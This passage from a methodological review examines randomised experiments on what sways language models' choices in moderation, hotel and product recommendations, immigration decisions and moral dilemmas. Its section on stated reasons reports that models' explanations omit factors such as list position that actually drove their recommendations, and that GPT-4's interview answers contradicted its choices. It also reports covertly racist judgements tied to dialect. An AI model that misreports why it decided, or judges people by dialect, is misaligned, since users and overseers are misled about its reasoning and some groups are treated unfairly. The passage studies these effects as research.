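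Two of the small models also chose the first post much more often than people did. Gemma chose it in 61 percent of pairs and Kimi-VL in 66 percent, compared with 49 percent for people. This happened even when the slurs were far apart, which suggests that the models sometimes chose the first post regardless of content, rather than favoring it only in close calls. If Kimi-VL did this in 32 percent of pairs, all its AMCEs would shrink to 68 percent of what they would otherwise be.

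### Context awareness or discrimination

Suppose a model flags the reclaimed slur less often when the author is Black. Given the same estimate, one can say that the model understands how the word's meaning depends on the speaker or that it applies a stricter rule to White authors.

Other estimates from the same experiment can narrow down the explanations for the gap. If the model accounts for reclaimed language, the author's race should matter for that slur but not for a generic insult or a complaint about a referee. A model that is equally lenient towards Black authors whatever they write is not responding to the meaning of a word. The gap comes from leniency towards Black authors if the model flags anonymous posts as often as posts by White authors, and from severity towards White authors if it flags them as often as posts by Black authors.

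Even a model that passes these tests treats two identical posts differently because of the author's race, and whether it should is a question about rules. X's policy supports both answers. It forbids attacks on people because of their race, whoever makes them, which suggests that the author's race is irrelevant. But a moderator first has to decide whether a post is an attack, and the author's identity is evidence about that. Oh's *From civility to parity* argues that supposedly neutral moderation enforces White, middle-class norms of civility, and that moderation should take identity and context into account. Kozyreva and colleagues, by contrast, see their respondents' indifference to who had posted as arguably a sign of impartiality. But their cases concerned false claims, and whether a claim is false doesn't depend on who posts it.

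A model that ignores who wrote a post can still flag one group's posts more often than another's. Suppose 5 percent of Black users' posts and 0.5 percent of White users' posts contain the reclaimed slur in a friendly sense. A model that flags every such post, whoever wrote it, has an AMCE of zero for race, but it flags ten times as large a share of Black users' posts. Leavitt's distinction applies here too, because the AMCE holds everything else equal, while complaints about automated moderation are often about differences that go along with race.

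A model that agrees with people may still discriminate, because people may discriminate too. Agreement also depends on which people are asked. Davidson's benchmark is a broad sample of Americans, with some groups overrepresented. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) instead asked gender-queer annotators to judge reclaimed slurs from posts by gender-queer authors, and varied what the annotators knew about the author's identity. People who use a term themselves may know better when it is harmless, but other people read it too.

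Some effects of identity are much easier to judge. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard American English. In a hypothetical murder case, the models also chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English. Speaking a dialect does not make someone less suitable for a job or more deserving of death, so context awareness is not a plausible explanation for these effects. The findings also show that hiding names and photographs would not make a moderation system blind to race, because the wording of a post can reveal the author's background too.

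## Which features move models' recommendations and selections

An AI assistant's recommendation can decide which hotel a traveller books. Several groups of researchers have randomly varied the features of hotels, products and visa applicants to find out which features lead a model to pick one option over another.

### Twelve models choose hotels

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, an audit from June 2026, tested twelve models as travel assistants. Each prompt described a traveller and five invented hotels, and the model had to recommend one and briefly say why. A program randomly set seven attributes of each hotel and its position in the list. All the hotels had four stars and were near the city centre.

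The traveller was a business person who valued reliability, a family watching its budget, or a couple who cared about sustainability. The researchers combined these three personas with nine wordings of the request and ran 112 tasks for each combination, or 3,024 per model. The table shows the effects on the probability of a recommendation, averaged over all models.

| Change in the hotel | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
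|---|---|---|
| Guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 | 30.9 to 32.4 |
| Guest rating of 4.3 instead of 3.9 | +10.1 | 9.4 to 10.7 |
| Price of $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 | −30.8 to −29.3 |
| Price of $189 instead of $129 | −21.4 | −22.2 to −20.5 |
| Eco-certification | +11.6 | 11.0 to 12.2 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 | 7.6 to 9.1 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 | 0.9 to 2.2 |
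| Chain instead of independent | −1.8 | −2.4 to −1.2 |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 | −0.5 to 0.7 |

These effects are larger than they may look, because the model recommends only one of the five hotels, which limits how large an effect can be. Consider a model that always chooses the hotel with the best rating and breaks ties at random. At least one of the five hotels is rated 4.7 with probability 1 − (2/3)⁵ = 0.87, and on average 5/3 of them are, so each hotel rated 4.7 has a 0.87 / (5/3) = 52 percent chance of being recommended. The model almost never recommends a hotel rated 3.9, so the largest possible effect of a three-level attribute is about 52 points. The same calculation gives 37.5 points for a two-level attribute such as eco-certification.

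Eco-certification had an average effect of 11.6 points, but the effect varied widely between models, from 0.2 points in one to 29.9 in another, which is 80 percent of the maximum. The narrow interval around the average doesn't cover this variation. All twelve models, however, favoured cheaper and better-rated hotels.

Rewording the request, setting the temperature to 0 or presenting the hotels as search results changed little. Two checks came out less well. A joint test found that the hotels' invented names, which should have had no influence, affected the results, though each name's effect was small. When the researchers repeated 108 tasks five times at a temperature of 0.7, eight of the eleven models they retested gave the same answer every time. Those models may have strongly favoured one option in every task, or some software may have returned stored replies. Two of the three authors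 work for a hospitality company, which also supplied the computing resources.

### From a logit weight to a probability

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied agents that buy a product instead of recommending one. The agent saw a screenshot of a mock online shop with eight products in two rows of four and put one in the cart. For each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines, the researchers generated 500 pages. They shuffled the positions, assigned badges at random and slightly altered the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews of real Amazon listings. They then fitted a conditional logit, which gave these weights:

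| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| First column instead of fourth | −0.30 | 1.12 | −0.26 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.90 |
| "Sponsored" tag | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| One more star in the rating | 4.91 | 8.30 | 5.39 |
| Logarithm of the price | −1.62 | −1.61 | −2.19 |

The effect of a weight in percentage points depends on how likely the agent already was to pick the product. Multiplying the product's odds of being picked by e raised to the weight gives the new odds, which can then be converted to a probability. For Claude Sonnet 4, an extra 0.1 stars adds 0.49 to the utility, which multiplies the odds by e^0.49, or about 1.63. If the agent picks a product 10 percent of the time, the odds rise from 0.111 (0.1 / 0.9) to 0.182, a probability of 15.4 percent. The same 0.1 stars would raise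 a probability of 50 percent to 62 percent, and a probability of 1 percent to 1.6 percent.

The conversion depends on the statistical model behind it, and a second experiment by Allouah and colleagues suggests that this model predicts simple comparisons poorly. They showed the agents eight products that were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 chose it about 71 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 about 85 percent. The weights in the table imply rates of only about 18 and 23 percent, averaged over the eight positions. A small advantage evidently matters much more when nothing else differs, which a conditional logit with fixed weights can't represent.

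GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest of otherwise identical products in about 9 percent of trials when the discount was small, although a shopper would want an agent to get such an easy choice right every time.

### What a better position is worth

An option's position in a list carries no information about its quality, so researchers have expressed the effect of position as a price. In the hotel audit, the models recommended the first hotel in the list about 2.9 percentage points more often than the average hotel further down. Raising the price from $129 to $249 lowered a hotel's chance of being recommended by 30 points, or 0.25 points per dollar. Being listed first was therefore worth as much as a price cut of about $12 a night (2.9 / 0.25, with a 95 percent interval of $8.60 to $14.90). By the same method, eco-certification was worth $46.

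This assumes that each extra dollar has the same effect, but a hotel lost 21.4 points over the first $60 of the increase and only 8.7 over the next $60. The first slot is therefore worth about $8 at the low end of the price range and about $20 at the high end. The audit's estimate of $126 for the top rating is larger than the gap between the experiment's lowest and highest prices.

Gemini 2.0 Flash also accounts for much of the $12 average. It favoured the first hotel by about 26 points, while order had little effect on most of the other models. If all twelve models count equally, it contributes more than half of the average advantage, and the other eleven would average only a few dollars.

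Position was worth far more in the mock shop. In a conditional logit with the logarithm of price, moving a product to the top row offsets a price increase to about 2.1 times the original (e^(1.22/1.62)) for Claude Sonnet 4. The same move offsets nearly a doubling of price for GPT-4.1, but only a 17 percent increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best columns for a seller also differed by model: the first for GPT-4.1, the middle two for Claude Sonnet 4 and the two on the right for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

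Prices like these depend on both how strongly a position affects the model's choice and how much weight the model gives to price. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured them by raising the price of one of two matched products until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, every model strongly favoured the first product. But the first slot was worth at most 3.2 percent of the price for the models that were highly sensitive to price, 14 percent for GPT-4o mini, and over 80 percent for two models that gave price almost no weight. Similarly, the first slot in the hotel audit was worth $19 for the business traveller and $7 for the family, partly because the models gave price more weight for the family.

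Buecheler and colleagues applied the same method to sentences that a seller might add to a listing. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product with "Only a few left in stock" 95 percent of the time, but a price increase of 1.6 percent canceled the advantage. When one listing said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product and the other said that 1 out of 10 returns it, GPT-4o chose the first only 72 percent of the time, but it took a price difference of 22 percent to cancel that advantage. These results don't fit a conditional logit with a single weight for price, in which the sentence chosen more often at equal prices must also be worth more money. An audit that reports only how often a phrase is chosen can therefore rank phrases in the wrong order.

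### Larger effects than in people

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (September 2025) tested 17 models in a simulated shop. Each agent had the pages for two similar products, from a set of 50 pairs, open in separate tabs. It could click, scroll and switch between them until it put one product in the cart. In two-thirds of the trials, the researchers added a sentence to one of the pages, saying, for example, that the product was a best seller or that experts recommended it. Thirty people made 50 choices each from the same set of trials.

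The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the probability that a product was chosen. The last column comes from separate pairs in which both products had the same rating.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Added sentence | Lower price, equal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 37 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 31 | 75 |
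| o3 | 78 | 15 | 8 | 83 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| People | 5 | 9 | 10 | not tested |

GPT-4.1 Nano barely responded to any of these features because it nearly always took the product it had viewed first. For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, price mattered much more once the ratings were equal. The imaginary respondent who flags posts shows the same pattern with slurs and replies. The pattern also fits the mock shop's eight otherwise identical products, where a tiny difference in rating usually determined the choice.

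The researchers describe the agents as three to ten or more times as susceptible as people. The comparison is less certain than this suggests, because only the added sentences had a statistically significant effect on people. Price had a 9-point effect on people. Since that effect was not significant, its standard error must have been at least about 5 points, so the true effect could be 19 points or more. The effects of price on most models were between 15 and 34 points, which may not be much larger. The gap is wider for ratings, which had effects of 30 to 80 points on most models and 5 points on people.

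A large effect is not always a fault. An agent that consistently buys the cheaper of two equally rated products may be doing what its user wants. Some of the added sentences also described real advantages, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and free shipping. A preference based on the order in which the agent saw the products is harder to defend. When the ratings were equal, 13 of the 17 models showed a significant order preference, and most of those 13 favoured the second product.

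### The immigration task

In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the immigration task that Hainmueller and Hopkins had given to American citizens. Each model judged 10,000 random pairs of profiles and answered every time. The table compares some of the models' conditional logit weights with those Mao and Zhao estimated from the human answers.

| Attribute | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
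|---|---|---|---|
| Has a contract with a US employer (instead of planning to look for work) | 0.61 | 2.37 | 4.39 |
| Graduate degree (instead of no schooling) | 0.89 | 2.21 | 2.45 |
| Doctor (instead of janitor) | 0.74 | 1.95 | 2.68 |
| Once entered without authorisation (instead of never having visited) | −0.59 | −0.73 | −3.80 |
| From Iraq (instead of India) | −0.63 | −0.09 | 0.36 |
| Man (instead of woman) | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.52 |

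Mao and Zhao report that a contract raised an applicant's probability of admission by 97.5 percent with GPT-4. This figure compares two applicants who are identical except for their employment plans. With a weight of 4.39, GPT-4 admits the one with the contract 98.8 percent of the time and the other 1.2 percent, a difference of about 97.5 points. The figure is not an AMCE, which could not exceed 75 points for an attribute with four equally likely levels.

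They also write that GPT-4 almost categorically rejects people who once entered without authorisation. That is true when the applicants are otherwise alike, but a contract carries even more weight. By the estimated weights, GPT-4 would prefer an applicant with a contract and an unauthorised entry over one with neither about 64 percent of the time.

The models' weights are mostly larger than people's, which may only mean that the models answered more consistently. Comparing ratios between weights avoids this problem. An unauthorised entry counted about two-thirds as much as a graduate degree for people, a third as much for GPT-3.5 and one and a half times as much for GPT-4. Relative to how much it valued education, GPT-4 therefore penalised unauthorised entry much more than the respondents did.

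The two experiments differed somewhat, however. One example prompt describes a German construction worker fleeing persecution, a combination that the original experiment excluded. People also saw a table, while the models received a list.

### Stated reasons and measured weights

Mao and Zhao also interviewed both models in a chat window, asking them to rank the attributes and explain their choices. Both models called work plans important, which fits their weights in the experiment. GPT-3.5 said that choosing an applicant because of gender would be discrimination, but in the experiment both models slightly favoured women. GPT-4's weights imply that it would admit a woman over an otherwise identical man 63 percent of the time.

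GPT-4's interview answers about nationality conflicted with its choices. Its answers suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks, but its choices favoured Iraqis and Sudanese over Indians. Mao and Zhao treat the interview as evidence of hidden bias, though the choices alone show no penalty for these countries. Neither result predicts the other, so an agency that wants to know how a model will decide has to test its decisions.

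The hotel audit made this comparison on a larger scale, using the reasons the models gave with their recommendations. For each model, the researchers ranked the attributes twice, by how often the reasons mentioned each attribute and by how much each attribute influenced the choices. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, with a median of about 0.69. With only eight attributes, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so for many of the models the agreement could be due to chance.

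The reasons the models gave did not always match the attributes that influenced their choices. List position accounted for 4.1 percent of the total influence of all attributes, more than chain membership or the age of the latest review, but the models mentioned it in at most 0.7 percent of their reasons. They also rarely mentioned the number of reviews, which accounted for 9.4 percent. One model mentioned the chain or brand in 55 percent of its reasons, although this attribute accounted for only 2 percent of the influence across all models.

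Some of these mentions may only describe the hotel. A keyword search counts "this independent hotel has excellent reviews" as a mention of independence, even though the model hasn't claimed that independence determined its choice. The omission of list position from the models' explanations is more troubling for regulators who want assistants to explain their recommendations, because a traveller who reads the explanation won't learn that the order of the list influenced the recommendation.

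### From the experiment to a deployed assistant

All these experiments test the last stage of a decision, when the options are already in front of the model.

| Study | The model's decision | Newest models tested | Evidence across versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* | One of five hotels in the prompt | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | None |
| Allouah and colleagues | One of eight products on a page | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | One update of Gemini |
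| *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* | One of two open product pages | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Several OpenAI models |
| Mao and Zhao | One of two applicants | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

All these models have newer successors, and the hotel audit also includes much older models, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini. An update can change the results considerably. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row, and its purchases shifted between products. In a later version of their paper, Allouah and colleagues call the agents' preferences unstable.

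Newer models may depend less on position, but the evidence is mixed. With ratings and prices equal, GPT-4o was 40 percentage points less likely to choose the product it had viewed first. The difference was 5 points and not significant for GPT-5, but 44 points for the smaller GPT-5 Nano. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that position mattered mostly when models put little reasoning effort into the choice. In every model that was less likely to choose products in the middle positions, more effort reduced that disadvantage. The same model may therefore treat sellers differently depending on how much reasoning the company running the assistant pays for.

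The hotel results would describe a real assistant only if its search step returned a similar mix of hotels in an order unrelated to their quality. A real search engine usually puts better matches first, and a hotel it leaves out can't benefit from a high rating. The assistant would also have to decide from a short card, without photographs, full reviews or follow-up questions.

The shopping results apply most directly to an agent that buys without asking. As *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) points out, Allouah and colleagues treat the agent as the final decision maker, while many assistants could show a shortlist and let the customer choose. In that case, a product only has to make the list, so a small advantage over the runner-up matters less. Page format seems less critical, because position and badges still affected choices when the agents received a plain text list instead of a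 screenshot. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect.

Information about the user can matter more than any of these features. In the two-tab experiment, adding one sentence about the user, such as that they were on a tight budget, made the agents follow that preference almost regardless of the other features. An assistant with access to its user's past purchases may therefore weigh products very differently from one with no information about its user.

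An immigration office would also need to ask a different question, because officers usually decide whether each applicant meets the legal requirements, not which of two applicants is better.

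## When attributes are not set at random: moral stories and free text

In the experiments described so far, a program set each profile's attributes at random. Researchers also calculate AMCEs, or fit similar regressions, for existing texts, such as stories from psychology papers and answers from chatbots. Nobody set the features of those texts at random, so a difference in averages between texts with and without a feature may not be caused by that feature. Research on moral judgement includes both kinds of study, and the first discussed here is a very large randomised one.

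### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. Each scene shows two groups of one to five characters, and the visitor decides which group the car spares. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Visitors see 13 scenes per session, one of which is entirely random. The other twelve are two scenes for each of six contrasts: gender, age, fitness, social status, number, and species (people or pets). In all twelve, a program also randomly sets which group survives if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. About 26 million scenes are possible.

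Visitors most strongly preferred to spare people over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than elderly ones. Awad and colleagues call this gap an AMCE, but it is on a different scale from the AMCEs in earlier sections. In a scene about age, one group is always younger than the other, so the gap could be as large as 100 points. A gap of 49 points means that visitors spared the younger group about 75 percent of the time. If a program drew each group's age independently, the groups would match in half the scenes, and the same visitors would produce an AMCE of about 25 points.

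The standard error of the age effect is only 0.08 points, but it doesn't account for who visits the site. Awad and colleagues describe their sample as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars. Among the 492,921 visitors who answered questions about themselves, none of the six characteristics measured, such as gender, income or religious views, reversed the direction of any preference. A different mix of visitors would probably change the sizes of the effects more than their directions, unless people who didn't visit differ in ways the survey didn't cover.

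The sizes also vary between countries. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses scores that run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest. For sparing the larger group, Japan scores 0, China 0.21, Mexico 0.53 and the United States 0.68. Japan's score means that its visitors had the weakest preference of the 117 countries ranked, not that they were indifferent.

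### Offering equal treatment

The Moral Machine makes visitors choose which group to spare, so they can't say that the car should ignore age or gender. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) argues that this is why people appear to want unequal treatment. The study asked 2,352 Americans and Britons directly how to program self-driving cars. When respondents had to choose, 87.7 percent would save women over men, but 97.9 percent chose to treat men and women equally when that was a third option.

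These answers don't contradict each other, because even a slight inclination can decide a forced choice when the options differ only in gender. The Moral Machine gives visitors other reasons to choose, which may be why their preference for sparing women was weak.

Awad and colleagues made a similar point in their reply to Bigman and Gray in the same issue of *Nature*. A visitor who wants the car to ignore age can decide by something else, such as whether the car has to swerve. The program sets that at random, so age would have no effect if every visitor did this. They also objected that Bigman and Gray's survey used the word "kill" in the first two options but not in the third. Bigman and Gray had tried another wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. That wording lowered support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 points on half the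 questions, but 92.6 percent still wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7 percent wanted it to ignore status.

The reply also included unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who set a slider for each preference after finishing their scenes. The midpoint of the slider meant equal treatment. The table compares the preference in the scenes with the most common answers to the other two questions.

| Contrast | Scenes | Sliders | Survey with a third option |
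|---|---|---|---|
| More or fewer lives | More | More | More |
| Young or old | Young | Young | Equal |
| Crossing legally or illegally | Legally | Legally | Equal (legally, with the second wording) |
| High or low status | High | Equal | Equal |
| Women or men | Women, weakly | Equal | Equal |

People favor saving more lives under all three methods, and they favor equal treatment by status and gender under both methods that allow it. The results for age remain disputed. The sliders may overstate the preference for the young, because each one started at an estimate based on the visitor's own choices in the scenes, and people often stay near a starting value. The survey may understate it, because equal treatment sounds good and commits the respondent to very little. Bigman and Paulo point out in a later paper that "equal" treatment can mean different things. For example, tossing a coin and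 always staying in the lane both ignore age, but they lead a car to kill different people.

### Language models in the same scenes

Researchers have given language models written descriptions of these scenes since *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023). Another early test, *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), mostly varied one dimension per scene and reported how often a model chose each side. The models in both are several generations old. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the larger early models came close to people's average preferences but exaggerated them, choosing almost deterministically.

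Part of the exaggeration comes from comparing a single model with the average of millions of people. Visitors spared the younger group 75 percent of the time partly because they disagreed with each other. A single visitor who always spared the young would look as extreme next to that average as a model does. Newer models are also more decisive than older ones. In a different set of moral scenarios, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and other recent models gave nearly all the probability to one answer, while Llama 2 often spread it more evenly. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models given the option of tossing a coin between two patients chose it far less often than people did.

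The largest recent test, Takemoto's *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), covers 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each judged 10,000 scenes, or 5,000 if it reasoned at length before answering. Takemoto calculated nine AMCEs for each model and measured their overall distance from the human ones. Models with ten times as many parameters were on average about 21 percent closer. Size explained half of the variation in distance, although the sizes of the proprietary models are only estimates. According to the fitted equation, reasoning also brought models closer, by about 30 percent at one billion parameters but only 9 percent at 100 billion. Once Takemoto accounted for size, newer models were no closer than older ones, but 95 percent of the models dated from 2024 and 2025,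 so this comparison could hardly have detected a trend.

Moving a model closer to the human average doesn't always improve it. That average includes a preference for sparing people of high status, which most visitors rejected when they could state their preference on a slider. A model that ignored status would be further from the average but closer to what most visitors said they wanted.

### MoCa's collected stories

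In *MoCa* (2023), Nie, Zhang and colleagues applied the AMCE estimator to stories that psychologists had already written. They collected 144 stories about causes from 20 papers and 62 moral dilemmas from four. In one of the stories about causes, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is on it, Billy climbs on although he isn't allowed to, and the horse breaks. The question is whether Billy caused it to break. In the moral dilemmas, the question is whether an action was permissible.

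Two experts marked which factors each story contained. The moral dilemmas had five factors, including whether the harm was avoidable and whether the protagonist benefited. Twenty-five people answered yes or no to each story, as did a range of models up to GPT-4. People were 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal, as estimated with the AMCE estimator.

The estimator gives a causal effect only if the randomisation assumption holds, meaning that a factor's level is unrelated to everything else in the story. Nie and colleagues argue in an appendix that their factors are as good as random, because the stories come from many papers that tested different theories. They acknowledge that their selection of stories may have biased the estimates.

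The argument is weak because the level of a factor can depend on which paper the story came from. Suppose two papers contribute 20 moral dilemmas each, one about runaway trolleys and one about war, and whether the harm is inevitable does not affect whether anyone approves of the action. The table shows how often people approve.

| | Inevitable harm | Avoidable harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley stories | 60% (16 stories) | 60% (4 stories) |
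| War stories | 30% (4 stories) | 30% (16 stories) |
| All stories | 54% | 36% |

The estimated effect would be 18 points, although inevitability has no effect in either paper. Adding papers helps only if such links cancel out. There is little reason to expect that with four papers of moral dilemmas, and some links would persist however many papers were added. For example, a death in a story is often inevitable because everyone, including the protagonist, faces the same danger, so inevitable harm will tend to come with a benefit to the protagonist.

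Other features of a story matter too. In one dilemma, the protagonist can save hundreds of children during the Second World War by killing five children of a particular race in an orphanage. People overwhelmingly refused. The victims' race and age probably affected the answers, but neither is among the five factors.

Adjusting for the other factors would be difficult with so few stories. Five factors with two levels each have 32 combinations, so there are fewer than two moral dilemmas per combination on average. Some levels are also rare. The experts tagged 67 passages for when an event happened, and 87 percent had the same tag, so comparing early and late events leaves at most nine passages on one side. Nie and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling their data, but resampling can't remove the bias caused by factors occurring together in the stories.

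MoCa's comparisons between people and models are somewhat more reliable, because both responded to the same stories. If GPT-4's estimate for a factor differs from the human one, the two must have answered some stories differently, but the difference may be due to something in those stories other than the factor. A better analysis would compare stories within each paper, since psychologists often write several versions of a story that differ by a few words. This would keep the original experiments' controls, but it would leave out every paper in which the factor doesn't vary.

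### Regressions on preference data

The same problem affects a much larger body of data. Companies and researchers collect pairs of chatbot answers and ask people, or another language model acting as a judge, which answer is better. They then use regression to find which features the judges reward. But each answer's features depend on the chatbot that wrote it, and they tend to occur together, so a long answer is often also more formal, more detailed and more cautious.

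In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a compromise and another alternative to 307 two-sided dilemmas. People wrote the alternatives for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. The 15 models tested chose one of the alternatives 41 percent of the time when a person had written them and 82 percent of the time when GPT-5 had. Choi and colleagues call this gap descriptive because no dilemma appeared with both human-written and GPT-5-written alternatives.

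The dilemmas in the two sets may differ, but human participants chose the alternatives at nearly the same rate in both, 60 and 62 percent. A difference between the dilemmas could therefore explain the models' choices only if it affected models and not people. More likely, the models responded to something in GPT-5's writing. The data don't show what that was, but it probably wasn't length, because all the alternatives were supposed to have about 25 words or fewer.

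Regressions try to separate such features statistically. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, collected 2,038 votes from users who had submitted a data analysis task and compared the reports of two AI agents. Their main regression is

log-odds that A wins = δ + (η_A − η_B) + α₁z₁ + … + α₉z₉

where δ is any advantage of being shown as A, and η is the general strength of the model behind each report. Each z is the difference between the reports in one of nine features, such as running time, words, figures and tables. The platform randomly assigned the two reports to positions A and B, so δ measures a causal effect. The α coefficients don't, because each agent decided how many figures to include.

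Reports with more figures and tables won more often, and so did those that took longer to produce. Users are unlikely to enjoy waiting, and "faster" was one of the reasons they could give for a vote. Running time is probably a proxy for some kind of thoroughness that the other eight features don't measure. Adjusting for the strength of each model doesn't solve this, because the same model can be more thorough on one task than on another. Slowing an agent down without improving its analysis would probably lose votes.

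Adjusting for other attributes can also remove part of the effect being measured. For example, working longer may lead an agent to produce more figures, and a regression that holds the number of figures fixed leaves out that benefit.

In these regressions, researchers have to think of the features first. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) used software to find them in 27,734 pairs of answers. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. They then used a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder to break the difference between the two answers in each pair into 32 features. GPT-5.1 described each feature after seeing five examples, and another model checked each description on 100 further pairs. Of the 32 descriptions, 18 passed.

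The researchers then used a regression that adjusts for length and the other features to compare human preferences with those of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three models favoured answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the reverse. On questions about academic life, many of the features were proxies for wordiness and formality. GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal answers, while people preferred short, informal ones.

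This method is good at suggesting hypotheses, but it misses a lot, and its regressions still adjust only for the features it finds. Wedgwood and colleagues measured how well the features predict a judge's choices on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 32 features scored between 0.61 and 0.66. They also trained a neural network to predict the choices. Its features scored between 0.81 and 0.84, but few had a description that passed the check. The embeddings therefore contain much information about the judges' preferences that the readable features leave out. If some of that information is correlated with formality, the regression will attribute its effect to formality.

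### Rewriting one feature

An alternative is to change one feature of a text and see whether the judge's choice changes. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did something similar with very short items in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*. They asked five models which of two numbers, baby names or fictional cities they preferred, and avoided longer texts because the words in them interact in subtle ways.

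In random pairs of numbers, multiples of ten won only 37 to 52 percent of the time, depending on the model. In pairs that differed in one feature and were as similar as possible in the others, multiples of ten won 81 to 85 percent of the time. This is probably because the models also tended to favour prime numbers and numbers with larger digit sums. A multiple of ten can't be prime, and its final zero adds nothing to its digit sum, so in random pairs these disadvantages hid the models' preference for multiples of ten.

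Even these pairs can't isolate the feature completely. Blumer and colleagues also counted being even and being a multiple of five as features, and any number that is both is a multiple of ten. The number paired with 340 must therefore be odd, like 345, or not a multiple of five, like 342, and some of the measured effect may come from that difference.

A regression on the random pairs predicted the results of the matched pairs well, with an average error of about 5 points for numbers and 8 for names. Adjustment can therefore work when researchers can list and measure nearly everything that matters, which is feasible for numbers below 1,000 but not for a page of advice.

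In longer texts, changing one feature usually changes others. Suppose a researcher wants to make this sentence more formal: "Don't mix these two, they'll make you sick." A formal version is "These two medicines should not be combined, as the combination may cause illness." It has 13 words instead of 8, no longer addresses the reader, and says illness is possible rather than certain. A judge who prefers the formal version may be responding to any of these changes.

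Rewritten answers also pick up the rewriter's style. If a language model rewrites informal answers formally and a judge compares them with the originals, the judge may favor the rewrites for the model's polish rather than their formality. The choices that Choi and colleagues recorded suggest that this effect could be large. A researcher can reduce it by having the same model rewrite every answer twice, once formally and once informally, and comparing the two rewrites. This removes the effect of what the rewrites have in common, but not of other changes that come with formality.

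### What a conjoint experiment on text would need

A conjoint experiment on free text would have to set the features before anyone writes the text. For answers to medical questions, a program could randomly and independently choose the question, a formal or informal style, a length of 100 or 200 words, and whether the answer includes a statement of uncertainty. A person or a model would then write each answer to match those choices.

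This works best for features that have their own place in the text. Davidson could swap one slur for another because his posts had a slot for it. An apology, a disclaimer or a reference to a source can go into a chatbot's answer in the same way, with a neutral sentence of the same length in the versions without it. To vary style, the writer has to change the whole text. The experiment would also need many texts for each combination of features, so that one striking phrase can't determine the result.

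Researchers would have to check that the writer had followed the instructions, by counting words and asking separate readers to rate each answer's formality and caution. Discarding answers that fail these checks could bias the AMCE, as discarding refusals can, so researchers should keep every answer and analyze it under the level the program drew for it.

Some combinations may not exist, such as a refusal that gives complete instructions, and the analysis would have to treat them like the doctors without a college education in the immigration experiment. The resulting AMCE would be the effect of telling this writer to be formal. If the readers' ratings show that formal answers also sound more cautious, regardless of the uncertainty level the program drew, the effect includes that caution. A company deciding whether to tell its chatbot to write formally needs this combined effect, but a researcher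 who wants to know whether a judge rewards formality itself would still have to separate formality from caution.

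## How a model's weights are compared with people's

A platform may want to know whether a language model judges posts the way its users would, and a researcher may want to know whether a model could answer a survey in people's place. Both have to compare the model's weights with people's. "Agreement" can mean several things, so a model can agree with people in one sense and disagree in another.

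### Measures of agreement

The table lists kinds of agreement roughly from weaker to stronger. The thresholds come from Hung and colleagues, who reran published conjoint experiments on language models.

| What agrees | Statistic | Threshold |
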